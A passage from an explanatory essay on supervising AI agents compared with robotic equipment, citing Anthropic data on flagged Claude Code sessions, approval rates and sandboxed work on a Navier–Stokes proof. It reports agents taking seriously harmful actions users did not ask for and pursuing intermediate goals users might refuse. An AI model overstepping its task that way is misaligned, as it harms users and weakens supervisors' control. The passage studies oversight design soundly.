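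The last difference is that an agent may work toward something other than its task, which isn't a concern with a rover. The agent chooses intermediate goals, and its user might have refused some of them. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged in May and June 2026. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such actions are in ordinary use.

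The figures also don't show that the agents had aims of their own, since a misunderstood instruction or a careless shortcut could produce the same result. But an operator can't easily tell which of these was the cause. The controls on a drone or a surgical robot are designed for equipment faults and human mistakes, on the assumption that a working machine does what its operator tells it to. People who supervise agents need more evidence for that assumption than the agent's own explanation.

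### Whether to close the gaps or work within them

Shneiderman's defenders can reply that these gaps are reasons to build agents as tools rather than teammates. An agent that pays invoices, for example, does not need to write and run programs. It could have five commands, a spending limit and a trained clerk who approves unusual payments. If only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, requiring approval for those would leave most of the work uninterrupted. Reviewers would also get fewer requests, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment did better when they had seen fewer.

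Critics can answer that agents are most useful for tasks whose steps people can't list in advance, such as finding an unknown fault or proving a theorem. A company could already automate invoices with ordinary software, but no one could have written a short list of commands for the Navier–Stokes proof, because no one knew how the proof would go. Narrow agents would also lose sales to broader ones if customers valued speed more than control. Anthropic says that business customers who use its automatic mode submit about 25% more pull requests, although the customers who adopted it may have been more productive anyway.

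The Navier–Stokes project suggests a compromise. OpenAI let the agents search for a proof in any way they could, but isolated them from outside systems and had a computer check the result. Giving agents freedom inside a closed environment, while strictly controlling what leaves it, keeps much of the benefit that critics want. This approach suits mathematics and much of programming, where someone can test the result before using it.

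It suits other work less well. An agent that deals with customers or patients can't work in isolation, and in law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it. Software development accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's February study, so much of the evidence on supervising agents comes from a field where work is unusually easy to check.
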